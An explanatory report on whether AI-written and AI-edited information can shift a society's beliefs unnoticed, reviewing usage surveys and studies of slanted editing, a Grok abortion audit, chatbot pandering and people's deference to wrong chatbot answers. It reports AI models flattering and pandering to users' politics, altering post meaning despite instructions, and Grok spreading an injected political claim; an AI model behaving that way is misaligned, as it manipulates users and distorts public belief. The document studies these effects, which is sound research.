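# Whether AI-mediated information can shift what a society believes without people noticing, and how to measure it

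## The claim and the terms it needs

AI-mediated information is information that an AI system has written, summarised, selected or edited before a person receives it. Examples include a chatbot's answer to a tax question, the AI-generated paragraph that Google places above its search results, and an email that an AI assistant drafted for a colleague. A few companies supply much of this material to more than a billion people. Some researchers and some of the people who run those companies worry that it could gradually change what whole societies believe.

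The strongest form of the claim requires few assumptions. Suppose the main AI systems share a slight slant on some question, meaning that their output consistently favours one side, whether or not anyone intended it. A person who encounters the slant once barely changes their view and soon forgets the occasion. But that person and hundreds of millions of others keep encountering it in different words, and it pushes them slightly in the same direction each time. After some years the average belief has moved, although nobody set out to persuade anyone and no single conversation mattered. In this report, drift means such a slow change in average belief, too small to see over short periods.

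The drift could therefore happen even if both common replies to the claim are true: that AI companies don't want to change anyone's mind, and that a single chat hardly ever does.

People often call this kind of influence "subconscious", which implies a theory about what goes on in the mind. "Unnoticed influence" is easier to test. It means a change in a person's beliefs or attitudes that they do not notice, or whose cause they do not recognise. A belief is what a person takes to be true, and an attitude is how far they favour or oppose something.

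### Altman's two statements

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has publicly raised this worry at least twice. At a banking conference on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked what kept Altman awake at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three fears. The first was that someone hostile might get superintelligence before anyone else and misuse it, and the second was that an AI system might resist human control. The third, which Altman found hardest to imagine, was that "the models kind of accidentally take over the world". In that case, people come to rely on systems they cannot follow, and "without a drop of malevolence from anyone" society may "veer in a sort of strange direction".

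Altman's examples that day were more about decisions than beliefs. In one, young people say they cannot decide anything without telling ChatGPT all about it, and then do what it recommends. In another, a future president can do no better than follow the advice of "ChatGPT-7", without really understanding it. Altman accepted that handing over a decision might be "the right decision in any individual case", but saw a problem with everybody doing it. These examples describe deference, which means adopting an answer because of its source, without assessing the reasons for it.

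Three months later, Altman discussed belief in a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 17 October 2025 and published by Conversations with Tyler as *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. He said he worried less about the rare cases in which a chatbot feeds someone's delusions than about "the whole world talking to this one model". He described a model that keeps learning from the world while the world learns from it, and in the process "it just subtly convinces you of something", with no intention behind it. Altman also recalled an acquaintance's warning never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on you, because it may be that nobody has found the right kind yet.

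Cowen was less worried. "I find people pretty hard to persuade," he said, speaking as a professor, and Altman replied, "I hope you're right." The objection has some force. If years of teaching shift students only a little, a slight bias in a chatbot's answers may not shift people much either. But students know who is trying to persuade them and of what, so they can be on guard. Cowen's experience therefore doesn't settle whether people resist influence they haven't noticed. Altman's remarks don't settle it either, since he gave no measurements on either occasion.

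### What could shift

"What a society believes" covers at least three things, which can change independently. For example, a city might be arguing over whether to charge drivers for entering the centre.

The obvious shift is in what people believe. Residents may come to think that such charges cut traffic, or that they don't, and this may change their attitude to the charge.

The way people check information can also shift. A resident who used to look up traffic counts, or ring a friend in the planning office, may now ask an assistant and stop there. In this report, truth-seeking means the habits and institutions by which people find out what is true: asking, checking sources, suspending judgement, disagreeing and correcting errors. Some people already use AI for part of this work. In a 2026 survey by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, a third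 of those who use chatbots for news said they also ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026).

The variety of opinion across the city also matters, because it affects the chance that somebody spots a mistake. Convergence means that people's beliefs become more alike, here because they rely on the same or similar systems. It can happen without changing the average belief, if the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents both move towards the middle. Some convergence is welcome, since people who all learn the same truth also end up alike. It is harmful when the shared answer is wrong and few people are left who disagree with it.

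A city could do well in one respect and badly in another. Its residents might hold more accurate beliefs about traffic than before but have lost the habit of checking them, which would do no visible harm until the assistant made an error.

### Slant without a campaign

In a deliberate campaign, somebody picks the opinion to promote, gives instructions and perhaps pays, and each of those steps can leave a document or a witness. Unintended slant is evident only in the system's output because nobody planned it, and the engineers who built the system may know no more about it than its users do.

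Hotel recommendations can be slanted deliberately or unintentionally. Cowen told Altman that GPT-5 had found every hotel but the first on his summer trip through France and Spain. Altman answered that if ChatGPT took payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one, the damage to users' trust would probably be catastrophic. That slant would be deliberate. But the system could also favor certain hotels without being paid, because travel writers happened to mention them more often in the text it learned from. Guests would end up at the same hotels, but journalists would have no payment to uncover.

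In most experiments on this subject, researchers add the slant deliberately because they need to know its direction. They did so in the longest one, an eight-week field experiment that used covert persuasion, which means slipping arguments into conversations about other things. Overt persuasion means arguing openly in a conversation about the topic. These experiments can show how a slant would affect people exposed to it, but not that the systems people use every day have one.

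### How many people use these systems

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (29 September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of separate people is probably lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, who counted signed-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with two accounts or two devices could count twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up 350 million in a year, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). The two totals can't be added together to count people, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people use both.

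About half of U.S. adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, though Pew worded the earlier question a little differently (Pew Research Center, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*, 2026). The most common use is looking for information, which 42% of adults report doing (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026).

News is a much smaller part of it. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories and found that 10% use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. Press Gazette (2026) found no rise in Britain or the United States in the same data. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 24% of people use generative AI each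 week to find information, while 6% use it for news. If AI systems are moving opinion on a large scale, they are probably doing it mostly outside the news, through questions about health, money, history or work.

Counts of chatbot users also leave out people who read AI-written text without ever opening a chatbot. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results and 30% said they did not. The remaining 10% were not sure, which is a small sign that people can read AI-written text without noticing it. People also receive AI-written text from each other. At the Federal Reserve event, Altman described office workers who have ChatGPT turn a few bullet points into a long formal email, which the recipient then has ChatGPT condense. He told this as a joke about etiquette, but in such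 an exchange AI rewrites the message twice before the recipient reads it.

### The links that must all hold

AI use leads to drift only if five conditions all hold, so a large number of users is not enough to establish the claim.

| Link | What has to hold | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | The main systems consistently favour the same side of a question | Answers balance out, or lean one way in one system and the other way in the next |
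| Acceptance | People adopt at least part of what they read | People check the slanted part, discount it or ignore it |
| Lack of notice | People miss the slant, or miss the change in their own view | People recognise the influence and can argue with it |
| Persistence | Some of the change outlasts the conversation, or new exposure makes up for what fades | The change has gone before the next exposure comes |
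| Spread | Enough people move the same way to shift the average | Too few people meet the slant, or other sources and other people pull them back |

Survey evidence on acceptance is mixed. The Reuters Institute found that only 20% of the public trust news from chatbots, but 44% of chatbot users do. In the 27 countries and territories where the survey asked about it, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to the original source. That is a little under half of the users, if they remember and report their habits correctly. The trust people report in a survey may also differ from how they act when they have a question for a chatbot.

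Unlike the other links, lack of notice mainly affects whether anyone can correct a shift in opinion, not whether the shift happens. People who noticed the slant might still be influenced by it, but they could complain, turn to rival products or challenge it through ordinary political argument.

The links also multiply, so a chain of plausible steps can produce a very small effect. In an invented example, a slanted answer moves readers who accept it by 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale of opinion, half of readers accept it, and a quarter of the change remains after a month. The average reader has then moved by half a point (4 × ½ × ¼). If a third of the population uses a rival system with the opposite slant, most of that shift cancels and the average moves by less than 0.2 points. Repetition could raise the total, but how much is an empirical question.

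### Reading the numbers

Studies of opinion use a few statistical ideas, which the city's traffic charge can illustrate. Researchers ask residents how much they support the charge, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). Five residents answer 20, 40, 50, 60 and 80, so the average is 50.

The standard deviation, or SD, measures how spread out the answers are. To calculate it, we square each answer's distance from the average (30, 10, 0, 10, 30), average the squares, which gives 400, and take the square root, which gives an SD of 20 points. Researchers use the SD as a common unit because studies use different scales, such as 100 points or 7 points. Here, a shift of 2 points is 0.1 SD. If the whole city's answers have the same average and spread and follow a bell curve, that shift raises the share of residents above the midpoint from 50% to about 54%, enough to decide a close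 referendum.

Suppose researchers want to test whether a slanted assistant moves opinion. They recruit 1,000 residents and let chance decide which 500 get it and which 500, the control group, get an ordinary assistant. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Both groups average 47 at the start. A month later the control group is at 50, perhaps because the local paper ran a series on air pollution, and the group with the slanted assistant is at 52. Comparing the groups attributes 2 points to the slanted assistant, whereas looking only at its users would attribute all 5. Showing in this way that AI caused a change is called attribution, and it is harder than detecting a change.

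Some people in the second group will not have encountered the slant, because they never opened the assistant or asked it only for recipes. The 2-point difference includes them, so it is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not the treatment reached each person. If the slant reached only half the group, and assignment did nothing to the other half, the people it reached moved by 4 points on average. The 2-point figure is the better guide to how a product would affect everyone with access to it, while the 4-point figure better reflects how the slant affects the people who encounter it.

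Finally, any two groups will differ a little by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repetitions of the experiment. With 500 people in each group and an SD of 20, the interval around the 2-point difference runs from about −0.5 to 4.5. Because it includes zero, the researchers cannot rule out that the assistant had no effect. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval around the same difference would run from about 0.8 to 3.2, and the researchers could be fairly confident that the effect was real.

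## What slant AI systems add to the information they pass on

AI systems can gradually shift what a society believes only if they lean the same way again and again. The easiest way to look for such a slant is to ask a chatbot for its opinion on, say, the death penalty. But people mostly use AI to look things up or to shorten or reword text, and a slant in those tasks is harder to see because it isn't presented as an opinion.

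### Where slant comes from

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, much of it from the internet. If most of that text mentions nuclear power in connection with accidents, the model will tend to do the same. Developers use much of the same text, so their models may pick up the same associations. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that models from different families expressed largely similar opinions, and they suggest overlapping training data as a possible reason. They also cite earlier work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that models tend to reflect the ideology that prevails in their developers' part of the world.

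Companies then refine the model with human ratings. People compare several answers to the same question, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The raters' politics and instructions can influence these comparisons. Raters may also prefer answers that agree with them, which encourages sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with whoever is using it. Because sycophantic answers lean towards each user's views, they can move two people's beliefs further apart, whereas an ordinary slant would push both in the same direction.

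*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a theoretical paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models an adviser who knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to keep the user content. Such an adviser slants the advice towards what the user would like to be true. Users who don't expect the slant mistake it for information. Those who do expect it can discount the predictable part, but they still learn less, because slanted advice responds less to the facts.

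The system prompt is a third source of slant. It contains the company's standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and which users normally don't see. A company can rewrite it in minutes, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive. Andrew Hall, a political economist at the Stanford Graduate School of Business, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. The slant users perceive depends partly on their own politics, but the result suggests that a few words of instruction can make a noticeable difference.

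Finally, many chatbots search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on which outlets the search returns and which of those the chatbot uses. An answer can be accurate in every sentence and still be slanted if all its sources come from one side. Good figures on this are scarce. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Because that figure combines three faults, it doesn't show how many answers were slanted. A wrong polling date, for example, is an error that favours no side. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) used a more informative design for six chatbots, assessing the accuracy of their answers separately from the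 types of source they cited.

An AI system can be slanted by people's decisions even if no one planned it. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* stresses that a model's political output reflects its developers' choices, and that companies have different goals for that output. Anthropic, for example, tests its Claude models for political even-handedness.

### An editing test

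Tsirtsis and colleagues looked for slant in how AI polishes other people's posts, a task that doesn't call for the AI's opinion. LinkedIn offered a feature like this for more than two years before dropping it in 2026.

The researchers used nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. Eight were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The texts, all by human writers, covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, nuclear energy and school uniforms. In the drafting task, a model turned a one-sentence argument into a social media post. In the improvement task, it reworked an existing tweet. In the system prompt, the researchers told the model to keep "the user's voice and meaning". For each text, they tried three wordings of the request and collected five outputs per wording.

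They then scored the opinion in each post using embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the researchers averaged the lists for human-written texts in favour and, separately, for those against. A new post scores close to 1 if its list resembles the average for texts in favour and close to 0 if it resembles the average for texts against. The final score combines five embedding models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. This method correctly classified about 87% of the tweets and 90% of the one-sentence arguments as in favour or against.

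The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before. One tweet, tagged #feminist, complained that wanting a better world apparently made its author ugly. A Llama model rewrote it to call the author "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, a bias of 0.26 towards feminism. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the effect, so its size is not typical.

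To estimate the average bias for each AI model and topic, the study used a statistical model that accounted for the original text's side, the particular text and the wording of the request. Otherwise, a few unusual tweets, each edited 15 times, could have skewed the result. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, showed a bias distinguishable from zero on all six topics in the Twitter data. The other AI models showed broadly the same pattern, except for a few combinations of model and topic with no clear bias.

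Gemma's edits moved tweets in favour of feminism, abortion and acknowledging climate change, but also in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so they don't follow one party's programme. Tone may be part of the explanation, because AI-edited prose tends to be upbeat, and a post that becomes more cheerful about its subject will often look more favourable to it. But tone can't explain all of the bias. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the model supported conservative views, the bias in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger versions of the line reversed it.

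The main estimates exclude posts that changed sides, because few users would publish a post that contradicts their own view. But these reversals were common, and on many topics most of them went in the same direction.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B: in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna: in favour → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
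| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The gun control and death penalty figures come from the drafting task and the others from the improvement task. Some reversals were misreadings. A Ministral model rewrote a sarcastic tweet about cracking ice, tagged #climatechangehoax, as a sincere warning tagged #ClimateAction. The tweet's author would surely have noticed. An author is more likely to accept a move from 0.704 to 0.965 without question, since the post still takes the intended side.

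The experiment had no human users, so it did not test whether people accept such edits without checking them closely. Most of the nine models are small open ones rather than the products most people use, and GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most of these topics. Still, models from separate companies often changed meaning in the same direction despite instructions to preserve it, which supports the part of the claim that sceptics might doubt most. Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how such edits might spread through a social network, which belongs with the later discussion of whole populations.

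### Why asking a model its opinion is not enough

The same researchers checked whether a model's edits follow its stated opinions. They had each model complete a statement on each topic, such as "Regarding abortion, I believe that", and scored the completions from 0 to 1 as before. Across models and topics, the correlation between stated opinion and editing bias was .41. Stated opinions therefore account for roughly 17% of the variation in bias (.41 squared), which makes them a weak predictor of how a model will edit.

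Atheism is the clearest exception. The models spoke favourably of it when asked directly, but their edits tended to move posts against it. The paper does not explain why, but its examples suggest a possible reason. Many of the tweets counted as "against atheism" are devotional and never mention atheism, and polishing made them warmer and more devout. Edits also made some sceptical tweets more religious. A Llama model turned one tweet's short logical argument that God is impossible into a reflection on how people limit God's power. A model could make such edits without any tendency to argue against atheism, just by writing the sort of uplifting sentence it usually writes about religion.

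A questionnaire would therefore have shown the wrong direction of slant on this topic. The gap between questionnaire results and the slant in a model's work could grow if companies train their models to decline political questions. Such a model would look neutral on any test that asks for its opinion, but its summaries and edits might be as slanted as before. To find the slant that users encounter, testers have to use the kinds of tasks people bring to the model.

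### Grok's visible and less visible slant

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions, such as one about a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The phrase refers to an unfounded claim that white South Africans, particularly farmers, are being killed in an organised campaign. xAI said the next day that someone had altered Grok's system prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised closer monitoring and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

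Users caught this slant within hours because the replies had nothing to do with the questions. If the altered prompt had affected only answers about South Africa, far fewer people would have noticed anything odd, and those who did would have had little to compare the answers with.

Tsirtsis and colleagues used the published prompts to look for that quieter kind of slant in "Explain this post", an X feature that has Grok supply background to a post. They took 78 tweets about abortion from an older dataset, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, all still online and no more than one from any account. They sent each tweet to Grok five times with X's own prompts. Grok returned three one-sentence claims each time, giving 1,170 claims in all. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, then classified each claim as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

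A claim could be true and still count as taking a side. For example, GPT-5.4 was given sample claims to show it how to sort them, and a statistic comparing the risk of dying from an abortion with that of dying from giving birth was labelled "in favour". The audit therefore measured which claims Grok selected, whether or not they were correct.

When Grok explained pro-choice tweets, 35% of its claims supported the tweet's position and 10% opposed it. When it explained pro-life tweets, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same tweet, the estimated gap in support was 24 percentage points in favor of pro-life tweets, with a 95% credible interval from 9 to 38. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the statistical model is right.) Opposition was an estimated 4 points higher for pro-choice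 tweets, with an interval from 1 to 8.

X's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers left out each in turn. The one that mattered told Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" and to remain objective. ("Based" is internet slang for saying what you think without caring who disapproves.) Adding it to the other three widened the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was distinguishable from zero. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and its author may not have had abortion in mind.

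The audit covers one topic and a small set of tweets from about 2016, and X can change the instructions whenever it likes, so only repeated audits could show how Grok behaves today. Its result also differs from that of the editing test, where the models mostly moved posts in favour of abortion. Some of the slant would cancel out if people used all these systems equally, but X users who press the button all get their explanation from Grok.

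### Do chatbots moderate their users or agree with them?

So far the slant has had a fixed direction. Two March 2026 analyses of how a chatbot's answers relate to its user's politics seem to contradict each other.

In the Financial Times article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots draw people away from the extremes. He used the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and according to the news site Hvylya, he had each chatbot discuss 61 of its topics several times with simulated users. On average, Grok nudged conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. All of them drew hardliners on both sides towards more moderate views, closer to those of experts. Whether that is an improvement depends on how reliable the experts are. The chatbots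 almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism.

James Rosen-Birch criticized Burn-Murdoch's method in UnHerd (2026). By his account, the simulated users were language models, half of which had been told what to believe based on survey data. Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's starting opinion and 20% on the chatbot's response. Rosen-Birch pointed out that the study cited for this weighting had tested models set up to persuade, in conversations with people, and that it did not support a universal 20% shift. He also doubted that we can learn much about people from how one language model responds to another.

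Another problem is that much of the moderation comes from the 80/20 rule itself. If a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, the rule shrinks the distance between any two users by exactly a fifth, whatever the answer is. The analysis can still show which way each chatbot leans, because that depends on the answers.

Rosen-Birch's complaint that the analysis ignores sycophancy is less fair, because Burn-Murdoch wrote that the moderating effect remained when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings. But this is a milder test of sycophancy than having a user keep arguing with the chatbot.

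In *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026), a DeepSeek model played five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive, in three tones of voice. Without stating their ideology, the characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o or Grok and tried to persuade it. A character ended the conversation with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it judged the case hopeless. According to the abstract, the chatbots ended up agreeing with the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations.

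That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the characters judged their own success and some of their positions were correct. For example, the mainstream liberal argued that US elections are overwhelmingly secure, and an accurate chatbot should agree.

The questions asked after each conversation give better evidence, because they were the same for every character. Asked whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT plainly denied it in about 60–70% of its answers to the most conservative character, but in more than 85% of those to centrists and liberals. The softer answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before saying that investigations had found no evidence. The answers barely varied on whether vaccines do more harm than good or on what causes global warming. The chatbots seem to have adapted their answers to the character where they could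 hedge without saying anything false.

The chatbots also adapted their answers on subjects that nobody had argued about. Both recommended different news outlets to different characters, although Grok suggested Fox News more widely than ChatGPT did. The far-right character received 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell.

Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, since real users express their politics less clearly and consistently. They therefore also examined 7,674 political conversations between real people and ChatGPT, scoring each side's vocabulary from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one unit higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 higher. Some of this may be the ordinary repetition of terms in conversation, since it is awkward to answer a question about voter fraud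 without using the term. Fortune (2025) reported similar evidence from MIT researchers, who studied 16 million AI responses about the US election and concluded that models "can be sensitive to steering".

The two analyses can both be right because Burn-Murdoch compared a chatbot's answer with the user's own opinion, while Bisbee and colleagues compared it with the chatbot's answers to other users. In an invented example, one user stands at 10 and another at 90 on a scale from 0 (far left) to 100 (far right). With no information about either user, the chatbot gives both an answer at 45. Once it has information about their politics, its answers shift to 25 for the left-wing user and 70 for the right-wing user.

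Both answers are more moderate than the users who received them, although anyone comparing the two would find a 45-point gap and call it pandering. Under the 80/20 rule, the answers moderate both users, moving the left-wing user from 10 to 13 and the right-wing user from 90 to 86. The rule would show no moderation only if the chatbot's answer were at least as extreme as the user's own opinion. It also doesn't account for the possibility that people may become surer of a view when a chatbot agrees with it.

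In the same example, pandering reduces drift. If the chatbot had given both users its answer of 45, their average opinion would have moved one point to the left, from 50 to 49. The tailored answers move it only half a point, but they leave the two users 73 points apart, compared with 64 if both had received the same answer.

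## Why people accept AI answers without checking them

A slanted answer can change what someone believes only if they accept at least part of it. People often accept answers without checking them, and doing so isn't usually careless. Patients don't repeat their own blood tests either, and someone who looks up the date of a battle in an encyclopedia rarely checks it against the archives.

Suppose a dermatologist judges moles correctly 90% of the time and a patient does so 60% of the time. A patient who always defers to the dermatologist will be right about 90% of moles, while one who overrules the dermatologist whenever they disagree will still be right about only 60%. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues along these lines in *Faith and Rational Deference to Authority* that it can be rational to defer to an authority even against your own reasoning.

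*Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) describes an old dispute about what justifies such trust. Reductionists think that someone's word justifies a belief only if perception, memory and inference give us grounds to think it reliable, for instance because the speaker has been right before. Anti-reductionists think that testimony is a source of knowledge in its own right. Chatbot users would often struggle to meet the reductionist standard, because they seldom find out whether an answer was right.

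A source that is usually right deserves trust, and chatbots are usually right on many questions. It can therefore be reasonable to accept an answer that turns out to be wrong. For example, a patient who sensibly trusts a system that is right about nine moles in ten will accept a wrong verdict on one in ten. Trust becomes a problem when it no longer depends on how accurate the source is. People may then rely as much on a system that is often wrong as on one that rarely is, or miss errors they could have caught.

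### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people's trust in an AI matches its accuracy by controlling when the AI was right. Across three experiments, 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles have a wrong answer that comes to mind easily. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

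Participants could choose whether to consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, in a window beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to a random half of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 worked alone. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They distinguished good advice from bad, but the difference was only 13 percentage points, even though a person can check these puzzles with simple arithmetic.

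Reports of this research give different figures for how often people accepted wrong answers. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Shaw put it at "over 80%", close to the first experiment's 79.8%. The figure of about 73% pools all three experiments, including one in which some participants had rewards and feedback that made them more sceptical. Both figures cover only the questions on which people consulted the chatbot. In the first experiment, people adopted the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of all the questions where one was available, because they consulted it on 52.8% of those questions and accepted its answer 79.8% of the time when they did.

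Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, even though half of its advice was wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among those working alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people were more often correct on the questions where they felt surer, but they were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

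In the first experiment, participants had no way of learning that the chatbot was unreliable, and they had good reason to expect ChatGPT to solve a short puzzle, so it was reasonable to follow it most of the time. The third experiment was a fairer test of judgement. Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were more selective, not just more suspicious. Yet they still accepted most of the wrong answers, even though they could see that mistakes were costing them money.

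This group had both rewards and feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects. In everyday use, people often get neither. Someone who asks a chatbot why the Roman Republic fell earns nothing for getting it right and isn't told whether they did.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept its wrong answers, and trust can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, comparing chatbot replies that took the user's side in a personal conflict with replies that didn't. People who received the agreeable replies trusted the chatbot 6–9% more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again, and participants often described such chatbots as "objective" or "fair". The study had no neutral replies, so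 part of the difference may reflect irritation at being criticised. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI and not a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

### How accurate an AI must be for access to help

Shaw and Nave report in their abstract that access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. If an AI is right on a share *p* of questions, the average change in accuracy is 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points, which is positive when *p* is more than 37.5%. In the first experiment's detailed results, the gain was 25.2 points and the loss was 14.3, which lowers the break-even point to 36%.

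People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, so someone who copied every chatbot answer would beat them only if the chatbot was right more often than that. The participants matched that score with a less accurate chatbot because they rejected some of its bad advice. They may also have asked it mainly when they were stuck and likely to be wrong anyway.

The same sum for the third experiment shows that the break-even point depends on how well people do without help.

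| Group | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Rewards and feedback helped people resist bad advice, but improved their unaided answers even more. A person who can solve most of the puzzles alone gains less from a good assistant and loses more to a bad one. The two break-even points for the third experiment are rough estimates, because each person answered only one question without AI. Nave told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that a good AI system "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong". Such a system would cause no loss, so its break-even point would be zero.

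Current AI systems are probably right far more than half the time on most everyday questions, so by this measure access to them helps. But the measure counts all errors equally, whether they concern a film's release date or the dose of a drug. It doesn't account for confidence, although people who are sure of a wrong answer may be harder to correct. It also compares people who have a chatbot with people who have no help at all, though people without a chatbot could often use a search engine or ask a colleague.

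The test's main omission, when studying drift, is the direction of the errors. An assistant that is right 95% of the time passes easily, even if the other 5% of its answers all favour the same side and reach millions of people. The test can't be applied at all when the slant comes from which true statements the assistant chooses, as it often did when Grok explained posts about abortion.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

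The puzzle experiments counted right and wrong answers, but people who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether AI changes how often people decline to answer.

The researchers asked everyone the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. To make the AI err, they chose details that online text rarely mentions, so a language model was likely to invent an answer, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered nearly all the questions wrong. The experiments therefore show how people react to wrong advice, not how often AI gives it. Some newer models failed on the hardest question but often answered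 the others correctly.

In the first four experiments, participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer. In the fifth, it appeared automatically, as an AI summary does on a search page. Some groups also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer by writing "I don't know", leaving a blank or typing at random.

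| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (answer shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

People with AI said "I don't know" less often, but they also gave fewer correct answers. With no money at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. A fall in "I don't know" answers is not worrying in itself, because people with an encyclopedia would also be right to decline less often. But if the advice had only filled gaps, the share of correct answers would not have dropped, so some people must have given up answers that they knew or would have guessed correctly. Average confidence, which only Experiment 2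 measured, was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

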